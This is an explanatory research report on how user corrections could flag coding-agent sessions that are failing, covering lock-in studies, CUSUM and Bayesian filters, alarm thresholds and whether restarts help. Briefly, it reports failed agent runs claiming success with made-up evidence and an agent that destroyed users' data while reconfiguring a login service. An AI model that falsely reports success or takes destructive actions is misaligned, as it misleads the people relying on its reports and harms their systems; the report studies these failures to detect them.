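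The most abrupt change appears in conversations between two models with no person involved. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), the models stayed coherent for several turns, but in most pairs they then began copying each other's last message and continued until the conversation ended at turn 25. These models seem unable to recover on their own, but a user would probably have interrupted them.

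### Command-line agents that do not recover

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how coding agents fail. It covers 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with automatic tests. The runs combined seven models with three agent programs, and 1,184 runs failed. A language model drafted labels for each run, and two people checked the labels against the full record and made the final decisions.

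The study divided each run into steps, each consisting of one piece of reasoning followed by one action. No user took part after the initial request, so each run counts as a single turn in this report. The study therefore shows what can happen within a long turn before a user has a chance to object.

Annotators marked the decisive error in each failed run, meaning the one that led to the final failure. The median decisive error came at step 7, while the median failed run lasted 27 steps. They also marked lock-in, the point after which the agent never got back on course. Lock-in came a median of one step after the decisive error, but in 44% of cases the gap was three steps or more. In runs where the failure became visible at all, the first sign appeared at about step 16.

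In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent continued as if it had worked, building an entire website in the wrong folder. The mistake first became visible at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project and got a message that there was no project there.

After lock-in, only 18% of failed runs stopped quickly. The agent ran checks that could no longer change the result in 28% of runs, mostly tried to fix the wrong problem in 24%, repeated an approach that had already failed in 15%, and reported success with made-up evidence in another 15%. The runs in which it mostly tried to fix the wrong problem accounted for 39% of all wasted steps.

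Of the successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one error, so errors alone did not separate them from failed runs. Visible error signals were about as common in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). But before recovery became impossible, the agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

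These findings fit a two-state picture in which the agent recovers quickly from some errors and gets stuck in others, but part of that structure comes from the labels. Every failed run must have a last point from which it could have recovered, so annotators who know the outcome will always find a lock-in, even if the run got worse gradually. The 92% and 37% are also averages over runs grouped by outcome, so they don't show that individual runs fall into two types.

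The runs date from May 2025 onward and used models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer ones have since replaced. No combination of model and program passed more than 45% of the tasks. Newer agents may recover more often. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, had already found that models were getting much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

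### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

Other researchers have studied the hazard, which is the chance that an agent fails in the next stretch of work if it hasn't failed yet. METR reports a 50% time horizon for each agent, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard is constant, which would mean that an agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by one time horizon.

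The earlier two-state example assumes a constant hazard, *h*. Under a constant hazard, an agent's 80% horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about a third, of its 50% horizon. METR found that the 80% horizons were only a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizons. Success therefore drops sooner than a constant hazard predicts and then falls more slowly. In 2026, Ord concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on.

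Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve doesn't justify this conclusion either. If an agent attempts 50 easy tasks with a 5% chance of failure in every ten minutes of work, and 50 hard ones with a 50% chance, 27.5% of the attempts fail in the first ten minutes. After half an hour, about 43 easy attempts and 6 hard ones remain, and only 11% of those fail in the next ten minutes. The overall hazard has fallen by more than half, although the hazard within each task stayed constant. Such a mixture can produce METR's ratio of four to six. The curve would also fit a hazard that rises within each task, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty.

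Repeated runs also help here because they show how much of the variation comes from the tasks. Zhao reanalysed METR's data this way, and none of the reliable estimates suggested a declining hazard. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the hazard seemed to rise. This interpretation assumes that the first part of a long task is as easy as a short task with the same content, which Zhao tested in a separate experiment.

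Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of simple calculations. When the chain had 24 steps, it got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps formed the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in 573. Most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added just 144 tokens (words or parts of words). A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when the chain grew from 48 steps to 96. So a long task can be harder from early on, and comparing long sessions with short ones can't show that the long ones deteriorated.

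Some runs did get worse along the way. If the risk of an error were the same at every step, the chance of completing 48 steps correctly would be the square of the chance of completing 24. In the first experiment, it was on average about 50 percentage points lower than that square, so the second half was riskier for at least some chains. When the model received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to the level of a short chain. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened because the list was shorter or because the model's earlier reasoning was removed. It involved two small models and no agents, but it suggests that a fresh start from checked work can undo some deterioration.

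### Errors that cause more errors

A session could also deteriorate because the agent's mistakes lead to further mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its value in a list and adds that value to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group of models, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

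The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length had a separate effect. That effect was smaller in larger models, and the largest were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history affected larger models no less than smaller ones.

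This mechanism falls between sudden and gradual failure. Each error makes the next one a little more likely, so quality can decline gradually. But a session that happens to start with a few errors will do increasingly worse than one that doesn't, and after a while the two may appear to be in different states. An observer could hardly identify this mechanism from the corrections alone, but a researcher could test for it by editing the errors out of the history. If the agent then recovers, the errors were causing the trouble; otherwise, the cause may be a misunderstanding or a task that is too hard.

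The effect disappeared in models that reason before they answer. Qwen3's thinking models stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and many coding agents now reason this way. In *SWE-chat*, more than 6,600 of the almost 18,000 sessions contain reasoning traces. But a coding agent's mistakes are also in the files it has edited, where they can mislead even a model that ignores its previous answers.

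Length remains a possible cause of gradual decline. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work in which models did worse as their input grew, even when the added text was only blank space.

### Ratings of real sessions

The success ratings of real coding sessions in *SWE-chat* don't obviously form the two groups one might expect if many sessions entered a failure regime early. Baumann and colleagues found that most sessions score high, with a thin tail stretching towards zero. The average is 73 out of 100, and only 12.5% of sessions score below 50. The paper describes its data as "bimodal", but this refers to who wrote the code that developers kept. In 41% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of it, and in 25% the human wrote all of it.

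A single peak in the ratings doesn't rule out two states, one working and one failing. The median session in Tang and colleagues' command-line data has about five turns. If a session had a 5% chance of switching to the failing state before each turn, 77% of five-turn sessions would never switch. Most ratings would be high, with a tail of failures, which is roughly what *SWE-chat* contains. A gradual decline could produce the same shape if most sessions ended before much had gone wrong.

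The ratings are also too rough for a dip test to establish whether sessions fail suddenly or gradually. When two people rated the same 90 sessions, only about half of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between sessions, and this much noise can make two peaks look like one. The rating model's instructions also included "weigh the ending heavily", so a session that went well until its last turn could score about as low as one that struggled throughout.

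The data also lack some sessions whose output the developer abandoned. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if these made up 20% of all sessions and were rated zero, the average rating would fall from 73 to 59. The distribution of ratings would then have a second peak at zero.

When the researchers read the 50 lowest-rated sessions, they most often found that the user had stopped the agent before it delivered anything useful, or that the agent had done work unrelated to the request. Neither problem clearly shows a session that started well and then went bad.

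### From one session to the next

Failures also cluster across sessions. Tang and colleagues compared neighbouring sessions in the same code repository. When one session contained a misalignment episode, the probability that the next one did too was 0.519, compared with 0.336 when the first contained none.

This could mean that problems carry over from one session to the next, for instance because the agent left faulty code behind. But lasting differences between repositories could produce almost the same figures. Suppose half of all repositories have an episode in 62% of their sessions and the other half in 20%, and nothing carries over between sessions. A session with an episode is then more likely to belong to a repository in the first group, where the next session is also more likely to have one. The probability of an episode would be about 0.52 after a session with one and 0.34 after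 a session without one. Some repositories could have more episodes because their code is harder to work with, their sessions are longer, or their users object more readily.

Some types of failure are more likely than others to recur from one troubled session to the next. Badly formed commands were about four times as likely as usual when the previous troubled session had also contained them, while faulty code was 1.6 times as likely. In one example, an agent wrote commands for the wrong kind of command line, a mistake that a new session on the same computer could easily repeat. Since a new session normally starts with an empty conversation, an overlong or error-filled history can't explain this persistence.

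### How far a two-state model is justified

For an alarm, whether the trouble lasts matters more than whether it starts suddenly. The Bayesian calculation at the start works if sessions differ in how often they draw corrections and those differences last for several turns. The repeated conversations and the command-line runs support both assumptions, at least for older models. Three corrections in a row predict the next turn about as well whether the trouble began all at once or gradually.

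Whether a session fails suddenly or gradually matters for measuring detection delay. A gradual decline has no natural starting point to count from, so someone has to decide how bad a session must be before it counts as failing.

A useful model should also allow for recovery, since most successful command-line runs contained an error that the agent overcame. In user sessions, recovery seems to depend heavily on the user. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9% of episodes, partly because users report failures more readily than they confirm successes. In 91% of these resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the user objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. The model should therefore allow for a correction being both a sign of a failure regime and the event that ends it.

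Each product probably needs its own estimates of the chances of entering and leaving a regime. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested three smaller coding models in six harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. The share of tasks a model solved varied by 28 to 44 percentage points depending on the harness, and its most common type of failure sometimes changed too.

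To test directly whether user sessions fail suddenly or gradually, someone would need to judge every turn without knowing how the session ended. The pushback labels in *SWE-chat* come close, because the labelling model is given only the conversation up to each message. Researchers could use these labels to check whether a switch between two states or a smooth decline better fits sessions held back for testing. But about one label in five is wrong, so they would need many long sessions to see a clear difference.

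## How can the rate and timing of corrections raise an alarm?

An alarm based on corrections tracks which turns the user has corrected and uses that record after each turn to determine whether to flag the session. Simple versions count corrections, while more refined ones weight each turn by how much it should change the estimated probability that the session has started failing. In every version, reducing false alarms means detecting failures later. At plausible correction rates, the delay is longer than most sessions.

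The examples below assume that users correct 45% of turns when the agent is working normally (*p*) and 75% when it is failing (*q*). The 75% is a guess, and the 45% is close to the pushback rate in *SWE-chat*, although that rate covers good and bad sessions together.

### Windows and runs

A window rule counts the corrections in the last few turns and might flag a session when the user has corrected at least four of the last five. A given five-turn window meets this condition 13% of the time in normal work and 63% of the time in a failure regime. But the rule checks a new window after every turn, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows as the session continues.

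Longer windows separate the two rates better. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, derives the smallest fall in a model's accuracy that a window can detect. The same reasoning applies to a rise in corrections. A window of *W* turns can detect a change from *p* to *q* only if:

*q* − *p* ≥ [1.64 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*q*(1 − *q*))] / √*W*

The constants 1.64 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. With the assumed rates, *W* must be at least 16 turns for a single look at the data. Repeated looks need a stricter threshold. In Şenol's example, a 20-turn window can detect a drop in accuracy of 0.24 with one look, but the drop must be 0.38 if the 5% chance of a false alarm has to cover all 67 looks.

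A run rule waits for *k* corrected turns in a row. If users correct each turn with probability *p*, the average wait for such a run is:

(1 − *p*^*k*) / [(1 − *p*) × *p*^*k*]

At the assumed rates, three corrections in a row occur about once every 18 turns in a healthy session, so an alarm triggered by three in a row would cause frequent false alarms. Five in a row take about 97 turns on average to occur in a healthy session and about 13 in a failing one.

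A run rule resets after a single uncorrected turn. If a user corrects four turns, accepts one and then corrects four more, a rule that needs five corrections in a row never triggers, although the user has corrected eight of nine turns. A window rule would detect this pattern, but it excludes everything older than the window.

### A running probability of failure

A filter based on a two-state hidden Markov model uses evidence from every turn but gives turns less weight as they age. After each turn, it updates π, the probability that the session is in a failure regime. As before, *h* is the chance that a normal session switches to the failure regime before a turn, and *r* is the chance that a failing one recovers.

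The filter first allows for a switch since the last turn:

*b* = π × (1 − *r*) + (1 − π) × *h*

It then applies Bayes' rule. If the user corrects the turn, the new probability is:

π = *q* × *b* / [*q* × *b* + *p* × (1 − *b*)]

If the user doesn't correct it, the filter uses 1 − *q* and 1 − *p* in place of *q* and *p*.

In the web-shop session, the user corrected turns 3 to 7 and turn 9. If *h* is 5%, *r* is 10% and the session starts out normal, the probability of failure is 3% after two good turns. The next five corrections raise it to 12%, 23%, 36%, 48% and 58%. The successful undo in turn 8 lowers it to 35%, and the correction of turn 9 raises it to 47%. The shop owner closes the window after turn 10 without commenting, so the filter counts that turn as uncorrected and the probability drops to 27%. A threshold of 50% would have flagged the session after turn 7, while a threshold of 60%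 would have missed it.

If the model is right, no other rule has a shorter average delay at the same level of false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) uses this classical result to study how soon a monitor can detect that a language model has started making things up. Using texts in which people had marked every invented passage, Itkin estimated a 0.4% chance per token of entering such a passage and a 91% chance of staying in one. Nobody has marked the start and end of failure regimes in user sessions that way, so *h*, *r* and *q* remain guesses for a correction alarm.

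### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

The CUSUM statistic, short for "cumulative sum", needs only *p* and *q*. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. After each turn, it adds the logarithm of how much more likely the user's behaviour is in a failure regime than in normal work:

- For a corrected turn, it adds ln(*q*/*p*) = ln(0.75/0.45) = 0.51.
- For an uncorrected turn, it adds ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)] = ln(0.25/0.55) = −0.79.

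If the sum falls below zero, CUSUM resets it to zero. If the sum reaches a threshold, the alarm sounds.

In normal work, the sum falls by about 0.20 per turn on average, so without the reset it would be about −4 after 20 healthy turns. If the session then began to fail, the sum would take more than 20 further turns to get back to zero. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), which applies CUSUM to radio signals, gives this delay as the reason for the reset.

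In the web-shop session, the sum stays at zero for two turns, climbs to 2.55 after turn 7, and ends at about 1.5.

The usual way to set the threshold starts from the average number of healthy turns between false alarms. Lorden proposed this measure in 1971, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work. He also proved that Page's CUSUM method comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms must be very rare. Later work showed that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, as *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes.

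### A worked example

Suppose that the alarm should average at least 100 healthy turns between false alarms. A threshold of ln 100, or 4.6, guarantees this. In a failure regime, the sum rises on average by:

0.75 × 0.51 − 0.25 × 0.79 = 0.186 per turn

The expected delay is therefore roughly 4.6 / 0.186, or 25 turns. Even if the user corrected every turn, the alarm would take ten turns.

A signal that is rare in normal work raises an alarm sooner. Suppose users interrupt 5% of turns in normal work and 30% when a session is failing. The 5% is close to the overall rate in *SWE-chat*, and the 30% is again a guess. An interruption then adds 1.79, and a turn without one subtracts 0.31. The average gain per failing turn is 0.32, so the delay falls to about 14 turns, although most turns in a failing session would still have no interruption.

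The two signals probably aren't independent, because an impatient user may produce more of both. If they were independent, their gains would add up to about 0.51 per turn, for a delay of nine turns.

These approximate delays are most accurate when false alarms are very rare. They follow from two rules in *Sequential change-point detection* (2022). The time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, and the delay is about the threshold divided by the average gain. When the target is as low as 100 turns between false alarms, the first rule gives a higher threshold than necessary.

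Whole-number scores make an exact calculation easy. Adding 2 points for a corrected turn and subtracting 3 for any other turn keeps nearly the same ratio as 0.51 to 0.79. For interruptions, the equivalent scores are plus 6 and minus 1.

| Rule | Healthy turns per false alarm | Delay in failing turns |
|---|---|---|
| Three corrections in a row | 18 | 5.5 |
| Five corrections in a row | 97 | 13 |
| CUSUM on corrections, alarm at 11 points | 105 | 12 |
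| CUSUM on corrections, alarm at 18 points | 660 | 21 |
| CUSUM on interruptions, alarm at 8 points | 108 | 7 |

An alarm at 18 points corresponds roughly to the threshold of 4.6. That threshold causes far fewer false alarms than the target allows, so a lower one can meet the target with about half the delay. The last rule mostly amounts to flagging a session when the user interrupts twice within six turns.

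An alarm that goes off after five corrections in a row does almost as well as the optimal statistic. At these rates, the choice of formula matters much less than how informative each turn is. Itkin found something similar when detecting invented passages. Among the passages each detector caught, the average delay was 31 tokens for a simple detector and 11.5 for the best one. About two thirds of the improvement came from scoring each token better, and about a quarter came from adding up the scores over time.

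The calculations also assume that turns are independent once the state is known, that *p* and *q* are the same for every user and task, that the score is zero when the regime begins, and that the software recognises every correction. The last assumption is especially important because recognition errors delay the alarm. If a classifier catches 79% of corrections and wrongly flags 21% of other turns, the apparent correction rates become 47% and 65%. The average gain falls from 0.186 to 0.061, and the rough delay at the 4.6 threshold triples to about 75 turns.

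Itkin's results suggest that detectors will perform worse in practice. The theoretical minimum delay was 1.3 tokens at one false alarm per 100 tokens, but the best detector took 11 to 13 tokens and caught fewer than a third of the passages. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the text, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

### Most sessions are too short

In Tang and colleagues' data, the median session has 3 user messages in code editors and 5 on the command line, and the 95th percentiles are 25 and 59. Sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have a median of one message, so in at least half of them the user never writes back.

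The first message in a session can't be pushback, because the agent hasn't done anything yet. A five-message session can therefore contain at most four objections to finished work, worth 8 points in the table's scoring. An alarm set at 11 points can't go off in a session that short, however badly it goes.

A rule for short sessions could flag any session in which all four follow-up messages are pushback. At the assumed rates, it would catch 32% of the sessions that fail from the first turn and wrongly flag 4% of the healthy ones. If one session in ten is failing, fewer than half of the flags would be correct. The flag would also come only at the user's last message, too late to save much of the session.

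Long sessions give enough time to detect a regime, but also more time for false alarms. If false alarms came an average of 105 healthy turns apart, a healthy session of 59 turns would have roughly a 40% chance of at least one. Confusing the rate per turn with the rate per session would hide this risk, and Itkin warns about the same confusion between a rate per token and a rate per document.

*Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) limits the chance of any false alarm within a fixed number of steps. Its lower bound on detection delay grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a 25-turn session with a 10% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection in time, the bound is about 17 turns at the assumed correction rates. This is a rough guide, because the bound is exact only for very long sequences. It suggests that no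 detector would be reliable unless the correction rate changed in the first third of the session.

Şenol's experiments with simulated data also suggest that single sessions contain too little evidence. In each simulated conversation of 100 turns, the model's accuracy dropped from 80% partway through. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, the detectors detected the drop within 33 turns in 80% of runs only if accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points. When Şenol pooled six conversations, a drop of 20 points was enough, and with 18 conversations, a drop of 10 points was enough. The detectors were told after every turn whether the answer was correct, which is better evidence than a user's reaction.

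The same study shows why alarms that learn what is normal from the start of a session can miss a failure. In real 100-turn conversations with three small or older models, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. One of Şenol's monitors needed 20 turns to fill its window and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't sound an alarm before turn 40. Most of the drop in accuracy had happened by then, and a monitor that uses those early turns as its reference will classify a failing session as normal.

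In most sessions, an agent has to respond to single corrections because it can't wait for a statistical pattern. An alarm that collects evidence over many turns could still be useful in the longest few percent of sessions, where a user may otherwise keep working with a failing agent for dozens of turns.

### What the timing of corrections adds

Under the assumed rates, the average gap from one corrected turn to the next shrinks from 2.2 turns in normal work to 1.3 when the session is failing. CUSUM and the filter already use this gap, because each uncorrected turn lowers the score. Timing also carries other information that a plain sequence of corrections leaves out.

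One warning sign is a user correcting the same thing repeatedly. Five complaints about five details may come from a careful user whose work is going well, but five requests for numbered pages mean that the agent isn't making progress. Litman and colleagues linked each correction in their telephone dialogues to the error it addressed. Of 311 first corrections, 143 (46%) led to a second correction of the same error. Of those, 84 (59%) led to a third, and 49 led to a fourth. Callers were therefore more likely to need another correction after two than after one. Some callers stopped correcting and restarted the task, but the system misunderstood 77% of these restarts. Litman and colleagues suggest that a restart could be a cue to call a human operator.

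An alarm could give repeated corrections more weight. If they occurred in 5% of healthy turns and 30% of failing ones, they would be as informative as the interruptions in the worked example.

Users who repeat a request are not always complaining. Saito and colleagues describe a user who asked ChatGPT for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then for "5 more", and who marked the answer in between as dissatisfying. A Japanese user told the assistant that it had the wrong television programme and repeated the request, but did not mark the answer as dissatisfying.

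Later turns draw more corrections even if no session gets worse, so an alarm that uses the same *p* for turn 2 and turn 30 will flag long sessions too often. It should compare the corrections at each turn with the usual rate at that point in sessions that ended well.

Litman and colleagues tested whether the position of a caller's turn in the conversation helps predict if it is a correction. Position alone gave an error rate of 29%, the same as guessing that no turn is a correction. Adding position to the speech recogniser's information about the current turn reduced the error rate from 24.2% to 20.4%.

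A change in how the user writes can also be a sign that a session is failing. Saito and colleagues compared two groups of English messages that followed a disliked answer. Messages in one group stood out only when compared with the user's previous message. They averaged 10 words, against 28 for the group that stood out under every comparison, and their style differed more from the user's previous message. An alarm could therefore compare each message with the user's earlier ones instead of with a fixed list of angry words.

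The advantage didn't appear in Polish, Spanish or Japanese. With the same detection method and input from the previous message, the Polish result rose by less than one point and the Japanese result fell by one. These samples contain only 6 to 26 conversations each, which is too few to tell whether the languages differ. The method also missed the request for "5 more", because the user's style had barely changed.

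None of these signs can appear before the user notices a problem. In *Predicting User Reactions to System Error*, Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts used the term "aware sites" for the turns in which callers first realise that the system has misheard them. They found that callers' speech in these turns differs both from their normal speech and from their speech when correcting the system. A typed message has no pitch or loudness, so a coding agent usually has to wait for the user to object.

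### Early warnings in telephone systems

Around 2000, researchers built working predictors of failing conversations for telephone systems that answered customers' calls. *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues, 2011) describes one of these predictors. The researchers used 4,692 calls to How May I Help You, an AT&T system that asked callers what they wanted and then handled requests such as collect calls or billing credits.

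About a third of the calls were problematic, meaning that the caller hung up, a human agent who was listening took over, or the system completed the wrong task. The researchers couldn't know why a caller had hung up, so some of these labels are probably wrong.

The calls were even shorter than most coding sessions, with 97% lasting five exchanges or fewer, so the predictor had to decide after one or two. A learning program derived if-then rules from 3,825 calls, and the researchers tested the rules on the other 867.

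| | After one exchange | After two exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.6% | 79.2% |
| Sensitivity | 31.6% | 49.5% |
| Precision | 56.6% | 79.7% |

Always guessing that a call would succeed gave an accuracy of 67.1%, so the first exchange added very little. After the second exchange, the predictor found half of the problematic calls, and four out of five of its flags were correct. This is much better than a correction alarm could do with two turns, but the predictor's rules used different evidence, mainly the length of the caller's speech and signs that the system had failed to recognise or understand it.

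The predictor could also use running counts of how often the system had repeated a question, the nearest equivalent to a correction rate, but the rules did not use them. Walker and colleagues suggest that two exchanges may be too few for such counts to be informative.

The predictor flagged 64% of the calls in which the caller hung up and 59% of those in which a human took over, but only 31% of those in which the system completed the wrong task. The system had no indication during the wrong-task calls that anything was wrong. When the researchers trained and tested a second version on equal numbers of successful and wrong-task calls, it flagged 79% of the wrong-task calls but also 39% of the successful ones.

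Litman and colleagues worked on the other half of the problem, recognising corrections as they happened. They had 39 students each carry out four tasks using versions of a train-timetable system, and 29% of the 2,328 turns in the dialogues were corrections. The best rules combined the sound of the caller's voice, the recogniser's output, the system's settings and the previous turn. Their error rate was 15.7%, compared with 25.7% for a simple rule that labelled a turn a correction whenever the system had just rejected what the caller said. The best rules found 71% of the corrections, and 75% of the turns they flagged were corrections.

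Adding information from turns before the previous one did not improve results further. However, the task was to label the current turn, so the longer history may still help predict whether a whole dialogue will fail. Litman and colleagues left it to future work to have the system change its behaviour when it detected a correction.

Walker and colleagues predicted failing calls early, but mostly without using corrections. Litman and colleagues detected corrections but didn't use them to flag failing calls. Both groups worked with recorded dialogues rather than live calls, and neither tested a complete alarm based on corrections.

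### No live test so far

No published study appears to have run a correction alarm on live sessions with a modern AI agent and measured its sensitivity, false alarms and delay. Research on live monitoring has focused on the agent's own behaviour. In an overview of live monitors for coding agents, *Cadence* (2026) describes one that maps the agent's actions to phases of work and looks for loops, and others in which a language model reads the record of what the agent has done. Tang and colleagues see Claude Code's /insights command as an early step towards running their own analysis on live sessions, but they report no trial.

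Researchers could first test the alarm by replaying the *SWE-chat* sessions message by message and calculating a CUSUM score from the pushback labels. They could then check how often and how early the score flags the sessions with low success ratings. This test would probably make the alarm look better than it is, because the model that rated the sessions also read the users' complaints. A fairer test would use an outcome that doesn't depend on what the user wrote, such as whether the developer kept the agent's code.

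## Where should the threshold be set, and does it transfer?

An alarm produces a score or a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be to trigger a response. The right level depends on how disruptive the response is, so weak evidence can justify asking the user a question but not stopping the work. Developers of coding agents typically advise users to change course after two or three corrections, but they publish no data to support those numbers.

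### Weighing false alarms against misses

Call the cost of responding in a healthy session *F*, and the loss from not responding in a failing one *M*. If the probability of failure is π, responding costs (1 − π) × *F* on average and not responding costs π × *M*. Responding is therefore cheaper when:

π > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a missed failure wastes 18 minutes of the user's time. In a healthy session, a clarifying question such as "Do you want numbered pages instead of scrolling?" takes 2 minutes, because the user has to stop, read and answer. The agent should ask once the probability of failure exceeds 2 / (2 + 18), or 10%. Halting a healthy session and starting again wastes 18 minutes of good work, so the agent should halt only once the probability exceeds 18 / (18 + 18), or 50%. In the web-shop session, the filter described earlier gives a probability of 12% after turn 3 and 58% after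 turn 7. The agent should have asked its question after the first correction, at turn 3, and halted after turn 7.

*M* should include only the loss that the response would prevent. If the question solves the problem half the time, *M* drops to 9 minutes and the threshold for asking rises to 18%. The formula also compares responding now with never responding, but a monitor can wait a turn for more evidence, so the best threshold is at least as high as the one the formula gives, especially for a response that takes a lot of time.

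In 90.5% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues identified, developers lost effort and trust but the agent damaged nothing, and in another 8.4% the damage was easy to reverse. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent reconfigured a login service and, according to the developer, destroyed existing users' data. If each such case wasted 10,000 minutes, or about a month of work, the average time lost to a miss would rise by about 7 minutes, and the threshold for halting would fall from 50% to 42%. The threshold should be lower still for an agent that can change live systems.

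### How often a flag is right

In *SWE-chat*, 12.5% of sessions have a success rating below 50. Suppose these are the failing sessions, and an alarm flags 60% of them and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 sessions, the alarm would flag 75 of the 125 failing ones and 175 of the 875 healthy ones. Only 75 of the 250 flags would be correct, so the precision would be 30%.

This precision and the cost threshold are both probabilities of failure, so they can be compared directly. At the costs assumed above, 30% is high enough to justify a clarifying question but too low to justify halting the work. To reach 50% with the same sensitivity, the alarm could flag at most 8.6% of healthy sessions.

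The 12.5% base rate is above the 10% threshold for asking a question, so under these assumptions an agent should sometimes ask before the user objects. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

The base rate of failing sessions is uncertain. Human raters gave 12 of 100 sessions an average score below 50, which agrees well with the model's ratings. But the data is missing abandoned sessions. If those made up 20% of all sessions and all counted as failures, the base rate would be 30%, and the same alarm would have a precision of 56%.

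The cutoff of 50 also matters because many users would call some sessions that score 50 or higher failing. Under the rating instructions, a session can score between 50 and 69 even when a significant part of the task is unfinished and the user has redirected the agent more than once on the same point.

### Rules of thumb from developers

Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to Claude Code, gives two slightly different thresholds for starting over. It advises users who have corrected Claude "more than twice on the same issue" to clear the conversation and start again with a more specific prompt. Later, it says "After two failed corrections, /clear and write a better initial prompt", because failed approaches clutter the conversation that the model works from. It says a clean session with a better prompt "almost always outperforms" a long one full of corrections, but gives no measurements,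 only a general statement that its advice has worked for Anthropic's own teams and other engineers.

OpenAI's *Best practices* for its coding agent Codex also sets the threshold at the second mistake, but it recommends that users ask the agent to review what went wrong and then update AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that Codex loads automatically. The guide also recommends staying in the same conversation for work on the same problem, "because it preserves the reasoning trail". Anthropic tells users to discard a history that OpenAI would often keep, and neither company cites data.

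Customer-service software uses similar numbers. According to Microsoft's *Configure the system fallback topic*, an agent built with Copilot Studio asks again by default when it can't tell what the user wants, and after two such prompts it transfers the conversation to a human representative. This rule counts the agent's failures to understand, so it works even if the user never complains.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent should reconsider its diagnosis once it has spent much longer on a repair than successful repairs usually take. They didn't test this rule.

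The limit of three corrections is plausible. A user who has corrected the same issue three times has repeated the correction twice. Suppose, as before, that users repeat a correction in 5% of healthy turns and 30% of failing ones. If the probability of failure starts at 12.5% and we ignore the evidence from all other turns, the first repeat raises it to 46% and the second to 84%, which is above the 50% threshold. Even if repeats occurred in 10% of healthy turns, the second would raise the probability to 56%. But these rates are guesses, and a high probability of failure justifies a restart only if restarting helps.

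### Does starting again help?

The largest test of restarts found that they usually made things worse. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents working without a user. A monitor scored each run after 20,000 tokens. In the main comparison, the researchers simulated stopping every run that scored below the median and replacing it with another recorded attempt at the same task. The two attempts shared a budget of 75,000 tokens, which left 55,000 for the second.

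Letting every run continue solved more tasks than restarting in all four combinations of model and agent program. In the largest collection of runs, continuing solved 46.2% of tasks and restarting solved 41.5%. Continuing solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of the 224 combinations of setting, budget and threshold that the researchers tried.

The monitor had some ability to recognise hard tasks, but when given one successful and one failed attempt at the same task, it scored the successful one higher only about half the time, no better than chance. If a task is too hard, restarting just gives the agent the same task with less budget. An alarm based on corrections could have the same weakness, because a hard task may draw many corrections in every session.

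In these simulations, each new attempt started with no information from the old one. But a user who follows Anthropic's advice restarts with a better prompt, and clearing the conversation leaves the edited files in place. Srinivasan and colleagues cite results from the FailFast–RestartSmart system that suggest keeping the edits helps. With one model and a target false alarm rate of 25%, restarting with the old attempt's edits raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting without them raised it only to 66.8%. Keeping the edits should also lower the threshold for a restart, because a false alarm then wastes less work.

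Neither result involves a user who restarts after several corrections, so the evidence for Anthropic's rule is indirect.

### Why one number transfers badly

Two products can use the same probability threshold if false alarms and missed failures have the same consequences in both. But the number of corrections that corresponds to this probability depends on how often users correct sessions that are going well, which classifier counts the corrections, and which model runs the agent.

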